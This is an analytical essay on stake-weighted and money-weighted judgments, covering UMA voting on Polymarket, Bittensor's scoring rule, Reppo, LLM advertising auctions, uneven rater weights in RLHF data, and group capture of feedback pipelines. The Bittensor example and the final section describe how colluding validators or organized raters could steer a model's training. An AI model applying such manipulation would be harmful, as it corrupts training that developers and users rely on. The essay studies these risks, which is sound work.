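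Some disputes are about what a question means. One market, with over $200 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the voters ruled that this was not a suit. In June 2026, a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace held up a $345 million market, according to Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026). The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes a company that sold bitcoin in late May but disclosed it on June 1. Traders disagreed about whether this counted as a May sale.

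The two sides in such cases already agree on most of the facts, so better information would not settle the dispute. These cases give a large token holder the most freedom to choose the ruling, because either one is defensible and nobody can show afterward that the chosen one was false.

### The cost of control and the gain from a false ruling

When the facts are clear, an attacker can buy shares in the losing outcome for a few cents and then get the voters to declare it the winner, so that each share pays $1. Liu and colleagues set out a condition under which this would not be worthwhile. The stake needed to control the vote must be worth at least as much as the gain from a false ruling:

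α × W ≥ π, or equivalently W ≥ π / α

Deciding a UMA vote takes 65% of the stake behind it, so if the most anybody could gain is $6.5 million, the total stake needs to be worth $10 million.

That is close to UMA's limit. At 51 cents each, the 19.7 million tokens in Betmoar's snapshot were worth about $10 million, and the 12.81 million needed for a ruling were worth about $6.5 million. At the token's peak price of $33.77, in February 2021, 12.81 million tokens would have been worth over $430 million. Rahman and colleagues warn that each successful attack could lower the token's price and make the next one cheaper.

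Liu and colleagues tested how often the condition fails in 3,029 challenged markets, using the value of the bets still open at the time of the challenge as the possible gain. In 24 of them, the condition required more stake than all UMA voters had. Open bets overstate what one attacker could win, because nobody could buy every losing share. But the test also checks each market separately, even though the same tokens vote on every open dispute. Betmoar's snapshot showed 17 markets under review. If a false ruling in each were worth $1 million, every market would pass the test alone, yet a group with $6.5 million of tokens could gain $17 million by corrupting them all. Liu and colleagues' full rule therefore adds up the stake required for all the markets in a round.

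The condition deters cheating only if cheaters lose the stake they used. UMA's rules treat the winning vote as the correct answer, with no independent check on whether it is true, so a majority that votes for a false answer would keep its stake and collect tokens from the people who voted for the true one.

The remaining deterrent is that a scandal could lower the token's price. Nethermind's *UMA Protocol* describes the original idea that buying 51% of the tokens should cost more than corruption would earn. But existing large holders do not need to buy anything, and they lose only as much as the scandal reduces the value of their tokens. If the price fell by 20%, a group with $6.5 million of tokens would lose $1.3 million, however much it had won on the bet, and the cheated traders would receive none of that money. *UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0*, the proposal that introduced the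 penalties, also lets administrators bypass the vote in an emergency, but that falls well short of a regular right of appeal.

Liu and colleagues propose locking voters' stakes for a time after each ruling and letting anybody post a bond to have a trusted reviewer examine it. The ruling would stand, but the reviewer could take the stakes of those who had voted for a false answer and use them to compensate traders. Liu and colleagues prove that manipulation would then be unprofitable, assuming that somebody appeals every manipulated ruling and the reviewer is always right. Traders would still depend on a central authority, but only in the cases that reached the reviewer.

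The plan also pays voters to check the evidence. If a check costs a voter $1 on average, a reward of about $120 or less would attract enough stake in 99% of the markets that UMA's voters could secure. The reward can be this small because one or a few large holders often have enough stake by themselves. Relying on so few people loses the accuracy that comes from pooling many independent opinions. That loss doesn't matter in the model, which assumes that anyone who pays for a check learns the right answer.

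The proposal does not cover ambiguous questions, where a reviewer would have no correct answer to enforce. Votes on an AI model's tone would have the same problem, but anyone who could profit from steering the model would still weigh the cost of control against the gain.

### What Polymarket has changed

The main reform since the minerals case came in August 2025, when UMA restricted the right to propose outcomes on Polymarket to an approved list. The list had 37 addresses, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). Anyone can still dispute a proposal, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* explains. The list should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes or how their votes count. Devor found more than three times as many votes in March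 2026 as a year earlier, although Polymarket was also handling more markets.

Polymarket has kept UMA out of its newer US platform, but its international platform, which generates the vast majority of its trading, still relies on token votes. Polymarket once refunded traders after a ruling it considered wrong. In May 2026, Chepkova reported that Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements were coming. Two months later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

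Polymarket also plans to issue its own token, which might replace UMA in settling disputes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. If the new token were worth much more than UMA, controlling a vote would cost more. But unless the rules also changed, traders could still vote on their own bets, and a majority that voted for a false answer would still keep its stake.

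## AI networks and auctions that weight training signals by money

A few AI projects use money to weight judgments about AI models themselves, whereas UMA's token holders rule on events in the news. Bittensor, the largest, uses stake-weighted scores to decide how much to pay the people who run models. Reppo collects preference data from people who lock up tokens. Researchers have also designed auctions in which companies or other groups pay for influence over what a model writes or how a developer trains it.

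Bittensor is a substantial business by cryptocurrency standards. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) puts the total value of its token, TAO, at $3.4 billion in March 2026, and the new tokens it paid out at about $1.2 million a day. Mainstream AI developers have shown little interest in such methods. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work combining the two technologies, concludes that decentralized governance has yet to see real adoption among these developers.

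### How Bittensor scores models

Bittensor consists of 128 subnets, which are separate markets for tasks such as text generation, image generation or protein folding. In each subnet, miners run AI models and validators rate the results, relying on automated scoring because the network produces so much output. Of a subnet's new tokens, 41% go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. Token holders who don't want to score models themselves can back a validator with their stake, which adds to that validator's weight, and receive a share of its pay.

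These scores affect models through pay, because an operator earns more by training or choosing a model that validators with large stakes score highly. The scores are not terms in a training loss like the weighted Bradley–Terry loss.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the calculation. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the operators. For each operator, the system then finds a benchmark: the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake have matched or exceeded. This is a stake-weighted median. The system clips any higher score down to the benchmark, then calculates:

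operator's share of pay = (sum of stake × clipped score for that operator) / (the same sum for all operators)

Suppose three validators score two operators, X and Y, and validator C secretly runs Y.

| Validator | Stake | Score for X | Score for Y | X after clipping | Y after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 35% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

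X's benchmark is 0.6, because A and B hold 75% of the stake and both gave X at least that much. Only A, with 40% of the stake, gave it more. Y's benchmark is 0.4, which B and C support with 60% of the stake. After clipping, the stake-weighted totals are 0.45 for X and 0.36 for Y, so X receives 56% of the operators' pay and Y receives 44%. Without clipping, Y would have received more, 51% to X's 49%.

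Clipping lowers scores that are too high but does not raise scores that are too low, so C's zero for X still counts. If C had copied B's scores, Y would have received 37.5% of the pay, so C's dishonesty moved about 7% of the operators' pay to Y.

The validators' own pay is supposed to make this unprofitable. A validator earns a share of the validators' pool by backing operators who end up well paid, and a penalty setting determines how far clipping also reduces the validator's credit for that backing. With the penalty at full strength, C would earn about 12% of the validators' pay, compared with 26% if it copied B. The validator and operator pools are the same size, so C would lose more as a validator than it gained as an operator. With the penalty turned off, cheating would be profitable because it would reduce C's share of the validators' pay only from 25% to 22%.

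The penalty applies to any validator who disagrees with the majority of stake, honest or not. A validator who correctly thought Y was the better model would lose as much as C, so Bittensor's validators have the same reason to conform as UMA's voters.

The median limits the influence of a minority of stake, but it gives one side complete control once that side holds more than half. Suppose C holds 51%, A holds 26% and B holds 23%, and their scores stay the same. Y's benchmark rises to 1 and X's falls to 0. The system then clips every score for X to zero, so Y receives all of the operators' pay. A plain stake-weighted average would have given X 32% of it.

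Bittensor states that its protection assumes that honest participants hold most of the stake. Bittensor's *yuma consensus*, a separate guide to the same rule, equates trust with stake more directly by describing the "most trusted validators (as measured by stake)" as the benchmark. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, the threshold is half of the active stake by default, and a subnet's owner cannot change it.

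Bittensor tested the rule in simulations with 64 validators. Honest participants with 60% of the stake needed to supply 60% of the useful work to keep their share from shrinking when honest validators gave matching scores, and 73% when those scores varied by 40% of their average. Manipulation is easier to hide when honest validators disagree, so the protection is probably weakest on matters of taste, where disagreement is normal. The simulations drew validators' stakes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, which makes large holders far rarer than they are on the real network.

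### Whether stake follows performance

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analyzed 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor, but their data come from its public blockchain.

The top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and less than half in only three subnets. These figures overstate the concentration among raters because they include operators, who do not need stake to earn their pay. Among validators, the top 1% held a median of 66%. The sum of the validators' squared shares had a median of 0.06, so a typical subnet had the equivalent of about 17 validators with equal stakes.

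Lui and Sun also measured how stake, pay and performance were related within each subnet.

| Correlation | Validators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and pay | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance score | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |
| Performance score and pay | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that Bittensor rewards stake much more than quality. The link between stake and pay is part of the design for validators, but it is surprising for operators, whose own stake does not appear in the pay formula. One explanation is that successful operators build up a large stake over time, since Maymin notes that operators and validators often stake what they earn in the same subnet. But the same correlation could arise if rich operators had an advantage from the start.

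The performance scores are also poor measures of quality. Bittensor defines an operator's "trust" as the fraction of its stake-weighted score that remains after clipping. In the example, this is 92% for X and 71% for Y. Trust measures how far validators agree about a model. A bad model that every validator scored at 0.01 would have perfect trust and almost no pay. The weak correlation between trust and pay therefore does not show that good work goes unrewarded.

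The validators' performance score has a similar flaw. It measures how closely they match the stake-weighted median, which large holders influence most, so large holders' agreement with it is weak evidence that they judge models well. Comparing validators' scores with independent experts' blind ratings of the same outputs would be a much better test of whether more accurate validators hold more stake.

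The evidence that a few wallets could take control is stronger because it doesn't depend on a measure of quality. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the level of the 88th-percentile wallet. In their records, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from between 1% and 2% to about 20%, with daily, weekly or monthly data. Counting the square root or logarithm of each stake gave only two or three times the original protection.

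But the cap applies per wallet, so a holder with ten times the permitted stake could avoid it by dividing the stake among ten wallets. The cap therefore brings back the incentive to split identities, which weighting by stake is meant to remove. The calculation assumes that nobody would split their stake this way.

### Bittensor since its redesign

Lui and Sun's data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share. Since February 2025, every subnet has had its own token, which people buy with TAO. A subnet's share at first depended on its token's price. Since November 2025, it has depended on how much more TAO people put into the subnet than they take out. Validators' stakes determine which models earn the most within a subnet, and investors' purchases now determine which tasks receive funding.

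Ownership still appears concentrated. Gaspar reports in *State of Bittensor* that in May 2026, the 20 to 50 largest holders in many subnets owned most of the subnet's circulating tokens. Only 21% of all TAO was staked to subnets, so only a minority of it was being used to choose among tasks. These figures are not directly comparable with Lui and Sun's, because holding a subnet's tokens is different from being one of its validators. Gaspar owns a company that supplies data on the subnets and discloses a benefit from greater interest in them, and Maymin co-owns a project that runs on Bittensor.

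The new funding rule has weakened the link between scores and pay. Operators often sell the tokens they earn, and those sales reduce the net inflow that a subnet's funding depends on. A subnet can avoid this by burning (destroying) its operators' pay. According to Gaspar, 67 of the 128 subnets burned at least 99% of this pay in April 2026, and only 20 burned none. In those 67 subnets, the stake-weighted scores had almost no effect on what operators earned and so gave them little financial reason to improve their models.

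People other than large holders also have power over Bittensor. The AI lab Covenant ran three of the 15 most valuable subnets, including Templar, which had trained a language model with 72 billion parameters. Covenant left in April 2026, complaining that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had too much control. Steeves disputed many of its allegations. But Gaspar describes a group of three people, with ties to the foundation behind Bittensor, who could propose and carry out changes to the network, including to the rules under which stake sets the weights.

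### Reppo's locked tokens

Reppo collects data that is closer to ordinary preference data. In its *Stake-Assured Human Feedback*, people lock the project's tokens for a period they choose, and they receive more voting power if they lock more tokens or lock them for longer. In each voting period, they use this power to support or oppose submissions to "datanets", markets for particular kinds of data. Reppo offers the resulting votes and rankings for training and testing AI models.

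Voting power also declines steadily during each period, so early votes count for more. Two people with the same opinion and the same number of tokens can have votes of different weight because one locked their tokens for a year or voted on the first day. Reppo says this rewards people who spot useful material before others. Steemit's formula had the same aim, but many members seem to have voted to earn the reward rather than because they valued the posts.

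Reppo is unusually direct in saying that locked money is no substitute for knowledge of a subject, and it does not claim that "capital concentration automatically reveals truth". Expertise is supposed to come from each datanet's owner, who chooses the task, sets the quality standards and can restrict voting to experts. Reppo does claim that, with good rules, competition between people with money at stake can find useful data faster than paying annotators a flat rate.

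That claim is plausible for a datanet whose owner selects competent voters, but most of the benefit might then come from the selection. A fair test would give the same experts the same material, weight their votes equally in one dataset and by locked tokens in another, and compare the models trained on each. Reppo reports no such test and names no model trained on its data. It does not specify how a developer should use the token weights. A developer who received each person's votes separately could include the weights in the training loss or leave them out, but one who received only weighted totals could not remove the weighting.

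### Auctions for influence over a model

An auction openly weights preferences by money. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) considers advertisers who share a single piece of AI-generated text. In its example, a fictitious airline and resort could each have their own advertisement, or a language model could write one inviting people to fly with the airline and stay at the resort. Each advertiser supplies its own language model and a bid.

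Language models write text one small piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the auction mixes the advertisers' models in proportion to their bids:

chance of a word = sum over advertisers of (bid / total bids) × (chance in that advertiser's model)

Suppose the next word will be "fly" or "stay". The airline's model gives "fly" an 80% chance, and the resort's model gives it 10%. If the airline bids 3 cents and the resort bids 1 cent, the combined chance of "fly" is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 62.5%.

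To set the price, the auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "fly" if its combined chance is higher than that number. If the number is 0.5, the airline's bid has changed the word from "stay" to "fly", and the airline pays 1.33 cents, the lowest bid that would have done so. If the number is 0.05, the airline pays nothing, because the word would have been "fly" even without its bid. If the number is 0.7, it also pays nothing, because the word is "stay".

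Under this rule, a higher bid never moves the probabilities away from what the bidder wants. Dütting and colleagues show that another natural rule, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, lacks this property. They demonstrated both rules with a publicly available language model and two advertisers. As one advertiser's share of the bids rose, the text shifted smoothly from promoting the other advertiser to promoting both jointly, and then to promoting the first.

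Influence over each word is thus proportional to money, whereas preference training usually exaggerates the heavier side's advantage. The auction also leaves the models unchanged, so its effect ends with the advertisement. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) describes a related auction in which advertisers pay to move a model's replies toward their preferences. This auction could apply to other disagreements about a model's behavior, but only where charging money is reasonable. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends the approach from text to images.

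*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies payments for lasting influence on a language model. Several groups, such as hospitals in the same city, share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The developer trains the language model to maximize the groups' total satisfaction, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

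If influence is free, groups have reason to exaggerate their size or how much they dislike their least favorite responses. Sun and colleagues prove that under most conditions, a group can do better by misreporting than by telling the truth. As a remedy, they propose charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others.

In a simplified example that ignores the penalty for changing the model, three hospitals must choose between brief and detailed notes. Brief notes are worth $40,000 to the first hospital. Detailed notes are worth $25,000 to the second and $10,000 to the third. Brief notes win by $40,000 to $35,000, and the first hospital pays the $35,000 that the others lose. If the second hospital falsely claimed that detailed notes were worth $45,000 to it, detailed notes would win. But it would then owe $30,000 (the first hospital's $40,000 loss minus the third's $10,000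 gain) for a result worth only $25,000 to it, so it does better by reporting honestly.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, an open-weight language model, with two simulated groups, one preferring harmless answers and the other humorous ones. A group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but adding payments made honest reporting its best option. Calculating exact payments takes a lot of computation because the developer has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out, to see what the others would have received. Reusing models saved partway through training avoids these extra runs, but honesty is then no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy.

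### Whether bids reveal strength of preference

Bids could in principle reveal how strongly people feel, which preference training barely captures. Someone who cares more about the result should be willing to pay more for it.

The trouble is that a bid also depends on how much the bidder needs the money:

highest worthwhile bid = gain in welfare / welfare value of a dollar

Suppose a rich person would gain 1 unit of welfare from one version of a model and values a dollar at 0.1 units, so they will bid up to $10. A poor person would gain 5 units from another version but values a dollar at 1 unit, so they will bid at most $5. The rich person wins although the poor person's preference is five times as strong. To win, the poor person would have to gain more than ten times as much as the rich person, because a dollar is worth ten times as much to them. If the bids set weights in proportion instead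 of picking a winner, the rich person would get two thirds of the weight, compared with one sixth if the weights were proportional to welfare gains.

Rules that reward honest bidding do not solve this problem, because both bids in the example are honest. In Sun and colleagues' design, weights depend on reported group size, and their proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to every group. If a dollar matters only a tenth as much to a rich group, that group does best by reporting ten times its true size and paying the higher charge, so its wealth still increases its weight unless the developer checks or limits the reported size.

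Economists reply that the winner could compensate the loser. If the rich person paid the poor person $5, the rich person would lose 0.5 units and the poor person would gain 5, as much as from winning. The rich person would still be 0.5 units ahead, so nobody would be worse off than if the poor person had won. This is a good argument for letting people trade influence when the money goes to those who give it up, but in these auctions it goes to the platform or developer. Paying the losing bidder the amount of their own bid would give them a reason to inflate it.

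Bids work better when a dollar is worth roughly the same to everyone involved. Two companies bidding for space in an advertisement are mostly comparing expected profits, and neither has a claim to win because it is poorer. But the person reading the advertisement does not bid, and neither do a chatbot's users if companies or token holders pay to shape its answers. Even a perfect auction would therefore leave out most of the people the model affects.

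Stake is a worse measure of the strength of a preference than a bid. A bidder gives up money for a particular result, while a validator on Bittensor uses the same stake for every model and keeps it afterward. Reppo, which describes its votes as "economically weighted conviction", makes voters divide their power among submissions, and this reveals what each person cares about most. But comparisons between people still depend on wealth. If a holder with 1,000 votes splits them 600 to 400 between two submissions, that slight preference creates a lead of 200 votes. Someone with ten votes who puts them all on the other submission reduces the lead to 190.

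## Unequal weights in ordinary feedback data

Most AI developers collect feedback from contractors, volunteers or chatbot users, without asking them to lock up tokens or bid for influence. Each comparison usually counts equally in the loss, but the raters still end up with very different weights because someone has to decide whom to recruit, what to ask them, how much work each may do and which answers to keep.

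*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the published documentation of six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and found few details of how developers choose raters, select prompts or discard data. The documentation mostly explains how raters record their judgments. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major developers virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. One of the fullest accounts from a leading company is therefore still Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

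### Recruitment and instructions

Anthropic recruited experienced US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Its researchers had also tried a general and international pool and thought its work was worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They also hired people through the freelance site Upwork, but Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data, and people outside these pools had a weight of zero.

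Recent research datasets have entry conditions too. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, accepted only people with a degree, fluent English and an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier tasks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings by 3,603 people in five countries. Its creators wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, but 69% of the raters in India were men, and people over 55 struggled with the rating software. Raters also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked written explanations in that language. The creators later selected a group of 2,215 raters that was more balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but training only on that group gives the other 1,388 no weight.

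Instructions can change all raters' judgments at once without changing how much weight each rater gets. Community Alignment's raters had to rely only on their own opinions. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred responses with broken web links.

Suppose 45% of the weighted vote favors response A, and a new guideline makes every rater ten percentage points more likely to choose it, raising support to 55%. If the starting model is undecided and β = 0.1, A's share of the trained model's outputs rises from 12% to 88%. Whoever wrote the guideline has more influence here than any rater, yet Chalkidis finds that developers often don't make clear who chose their training objectives.

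### How a few people supply most of the comparisons

Early in their project, Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. They assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, then kept working with a select group. They did not screen workers on the quality of their comparisons, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge responses well. When the researchers later checked, workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The pool of workers changed over time, so the 80% figure may not hold for the finished dataset.

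Suppose a dataset has 200 raters, of whom 20 supply 80% of the comparisons in equal amounts and the other 180 supply the remaining 20% in equal amounts. Each prolific rater has a weight of 0.04, which is 36 times the weight of an occasional rater. Then:

sum of squared weights = 20 × 0.04² + 180 × (0.2 / 180)² = 0.0322

effective number of raters = 1 / 0.0322 ≈ 31

Recruiting more occasional raters would barely raise the effective number, which would still be about 31 if 1,800 of them shared the same 20%. If 13 of the 20 prolific raters preferred A while the other 187 people all preferred B, A would win with 52% of the weight.

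Volunteers can also contribute unequal amounts of feedback. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset built by more than 13,500 volunteers, in which a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data. Points and leaderboards encouraged people to contribute more. When several volunteers ranked the same responses, the project merged their rankings into one. This limited a power user's influence on any single prompt, but not the number of prompts that person could judge.

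Feedback is spread much more evenly across raters in the two recent research datasets. PrivacyAlign limited each of its 599 raters to one batch of six samples, so their weights are nearly equal. In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations, containing 67 comparisons, and the most active completed 249 conversations. Since at least half of the raters completed 26 or more, the dataset must contain over 46,000 conversations, and the most active rater supplied at most about 0.5% of them. By comparison, Anthropic's 20 prolific workers averaged about 4% each. Concentration is avoidable, but neither dataset shows how evenly companies now divide the rating work for their own models.

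Without a limit on how much each user contributes, heavy users may get much more weight than others. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 2% of the users who wrote fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting one conversation per user cut fiction's share of the collection from 34% to 7.1%. The data are conversations rather than ratings, and the number of users is an estimate. But if people rated responses as often as they chatted, fiction would get nearly five times the weight it would if each user counted once.

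*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) calls giving every rater equal weight "one person, one voice". Equal weighting makes the result noisier when raters have done very different amounts of work. If the 200 raters made 10,000 independent comparisons, equalizing their weights would make the result only as precise as one from about 2,460 equally weighted comparisons, because raters with about eleven comparisons each would carry 90% of the weight. A developer who expects prolific and occasional raters to agree may reasonably prefer the unequal weights.

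### Which judgments survive filtering

Anthropic's workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally. Suppose two people each make 100 comparisons, and a cautious one marks 40 as weak while a decisive one marks 10. The decisive person gets one and a half times the other's weight because of how they answer. Dropping close calls also removes evidence that two responses were almost equally good, so the reward model is likely to exaggerate the gaps between scores.

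Developers may also discard data when raters disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering out or down-weighting contested items as part of current practice. If two groups agree on 80 prompts and disagree on 20, removing the 20 discards both groups' preferences on the questions that divide them and makes the groups look identical in the remaining data. The model's behavior on those questions will then depend on its earlier training and on how the reward model generalizes from the other prompts.

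Averaging raters' scores keeps the prompts they disagree on but hides the disagreement. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, originally gave only the mean of several people's scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* explains that the dataset's creators have since released the individual scores, so other researchers can choose their own weights.

Weighting raters by estimated reliability can unintentionally penalize those who judge few samples. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of raters in the MultiPref preference dataset. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged too few samples for a stable estimate. A developer who used these scores directly as weights would further reduce the influence of people who already had very little, without good evidence that they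 judged badly.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter chatbot users' feedback. The method shows users responses from a stronger and a weaker model, infers how attentive they are from how often they choose the stronger one, and keeps only the attentive users' choices. This should remove careless clicks, but it could also remove the choices of users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style. Both methods are research proposals, and neither paper is evidence that the large companies weight their users this way.

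### Whose ratings companies may train on

Companies also collect ratings from the people who use their products. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers both individuals and businesses. Anthropic has two articles titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumers and one for businesses. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its guide cover individuals, and a separate guide covers Workspace, Google's office software. The table shows what these policies allow the companies to use for training.

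| Material | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Chats that an individual sends feedback on | Yes, even after opting out | Yes | Yes, even with "Keep activity" off |
| Business customers' chats | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission |
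| Business customers' ratings | Only if the customer opts in | Yes | No, for the models behind Workspace's AI features |

A single click can give a developer much more data than the rating itself. At OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down makes the whole conversation available for training, and at Google, feedback can bring in the last 24 hours of a user's chats. People who rarely give feedback contribute little to this data, whatever they think of the product. User feedback is also more exposed to deliberate manipulation than ratings from a vetted workforce, because anyone can open an account and start rating.

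Paying does not change whether an individual's content is eligible for training. Anthropic, for example, applies the same rule to its free plan and its paid Pro and Max plans. Some of Google's business products do distinguish between free and paid use, and exclude paying customers' content from training. Under the *Gemini Enterprise* terms, Google may train on content from the Starter Edition unless the customer opts out. The *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* rule out using content from paid services to improve products. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) made a similar distinction for software developers.

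These policies establish what data a company may use, but not how many ratings reach a reward model or how much each one counts. The number may be small, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that professional workforces generate the preference datasets for the most popular models. Chalkidis also finds that developers increasingly rely on feedback from AI models that apply written objectives. This moves influence from raters to whoever writes the objectives.

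### Where money enters

No major developer has a published policy of weighting ratings by the rater's wealth or spending. Excluding business accounts by default probably gives the richest customers less influence. A bank with 50,000 employees may contribute no chats, while a student on a free plan can contribute every day.

Large customers can still contribute to training in other ways, however. OpenAI lets organizations that use its API, the service for building software on its models, share feedback, evaluations and fine-tuning data to inform future training and testing. Anthropic trains on the chats of commercial customers who join its Development Partner Program. A rich company can more easily afford specialists to write a detailed evaluation, which could matter more than thousands of ratings if a developer used it to choose between versions of a model. It is unknown whether these options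 outweigh the default exclusion, because the companies publish no figures on either.

Among paid raters, wealth may even reduce influence. Community Alignment's vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At those rates, $9,000 buys 100 hours at the top of the range or about 320 at the bottom, so a developer who wants as many comparisons as possible has a reason to hire cheaper raters. A developer who needs doctors or lawyers will still have to pay for them. People with high incomes are also less likely to want the work. The claim that wealth may reduce influence is an inference from the pay rates.

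The developer's money has the clearest influence, because the developer who pays the raters also writes their instructions and decides which of their answers to keep. Coyne would call these raters an extension of the designers when the instructions leave them little discretion. In that case, the raters' relative weights matter less than the instructions.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

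Weighting assumes that each rater has a preference to weight. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the scores the same person gave to nearly identical material. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%.

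One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave identical material clearly different scores. They concluded that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion, and in 14 the rater had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings.

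The results apply less directly to comparisons. Someone in a generous mood may score both responses 20 points higher and still choose the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

On such questions, the choice of raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward permissiveness, but some of the difference may come from how they measured consistency. A person who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely be 15 points inconsistent,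 so removing inconsistent raters may favor strict ones even if they are no more attentive than others.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in consistency between raters, so there is no obvious reason to expect wealth to predict reliability. A rater's answers could also vary with fatigue or mood. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes ways to check for these effects, which would matter most in datasets that depend on a few prolific raters.

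Giving less weight to people who answer at random reduces noise, but it cannot reveal a preference if the raters have none. Suppose no rater cares which of two responses is better, but the screen layout leads each of them to choose A 60% of the time. Weighting by person, by number of comparisons or by stake gives the same expected result, 60% support for A. Training would then amplify this bias toward A. A developer could detect the problem by showing some raters the same pair again with the positions reversed.

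## How an organized group captures a feedback pipeline

A group captures a feedback pipeline when it gains enough influence over the feedback to steer what a model learns against the other raters' wishes. For example, 20 people who prefer brief answers might open extra accounts or buy tokens until their feedback makes the model brief. It isn't capture if the model becomes brief because 60 of 100 raters prefer brief answers, since the other 40 have only lost an ordinary disagreement. Stake-weighted systems let people buy tokens, so a group can capture the feedback without breaking any rule.

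Random errors do much less damage than a group that pushes in one direction. Suppose 60% of ratings favor response A. If careless raters reverse 15% of all ratings at random, support for A falls only to 57%, because some of the mistakes cancel out. If a group instead switches 15% of all ratings from A to B, support falls to 45%. With an undecided starting model and β = 0.1, the trained model would produce A 94% of the time after the random errors and 12% of the time after the group's switches.

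The ratings alone may not reveal whether a group has captured them or just has different tastes. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to remove raters' systematic biases from training, acknowledges that the data determine those biases only up to a common offset. A developer can see that one rater favors long answers more than another does, but not whether their shared preference for length is a bias or a sign of quality. Someone has to make a value judgment to decide that.

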